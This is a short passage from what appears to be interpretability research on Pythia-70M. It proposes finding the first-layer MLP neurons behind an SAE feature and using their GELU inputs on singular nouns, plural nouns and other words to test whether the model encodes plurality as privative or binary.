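The next step for Pythia-70M would be to find which of the 2,048 neurons in the first MLP produce the SAE feature 0:mlp:134. A neuron's share is the difference between its activations on plural and singular nouns, multiplied by the dot product of its output vector with the feature's direction. Researchers could then record the inputs to GELU for the neurons with the largest shares, on singular nouns, plural nouns and other words. The plural is privative at this point in the model if singular nouns and other words give similar inputs. It is binary if the inputs for singular and plural nouns fall on opposite sides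 of those for other words.
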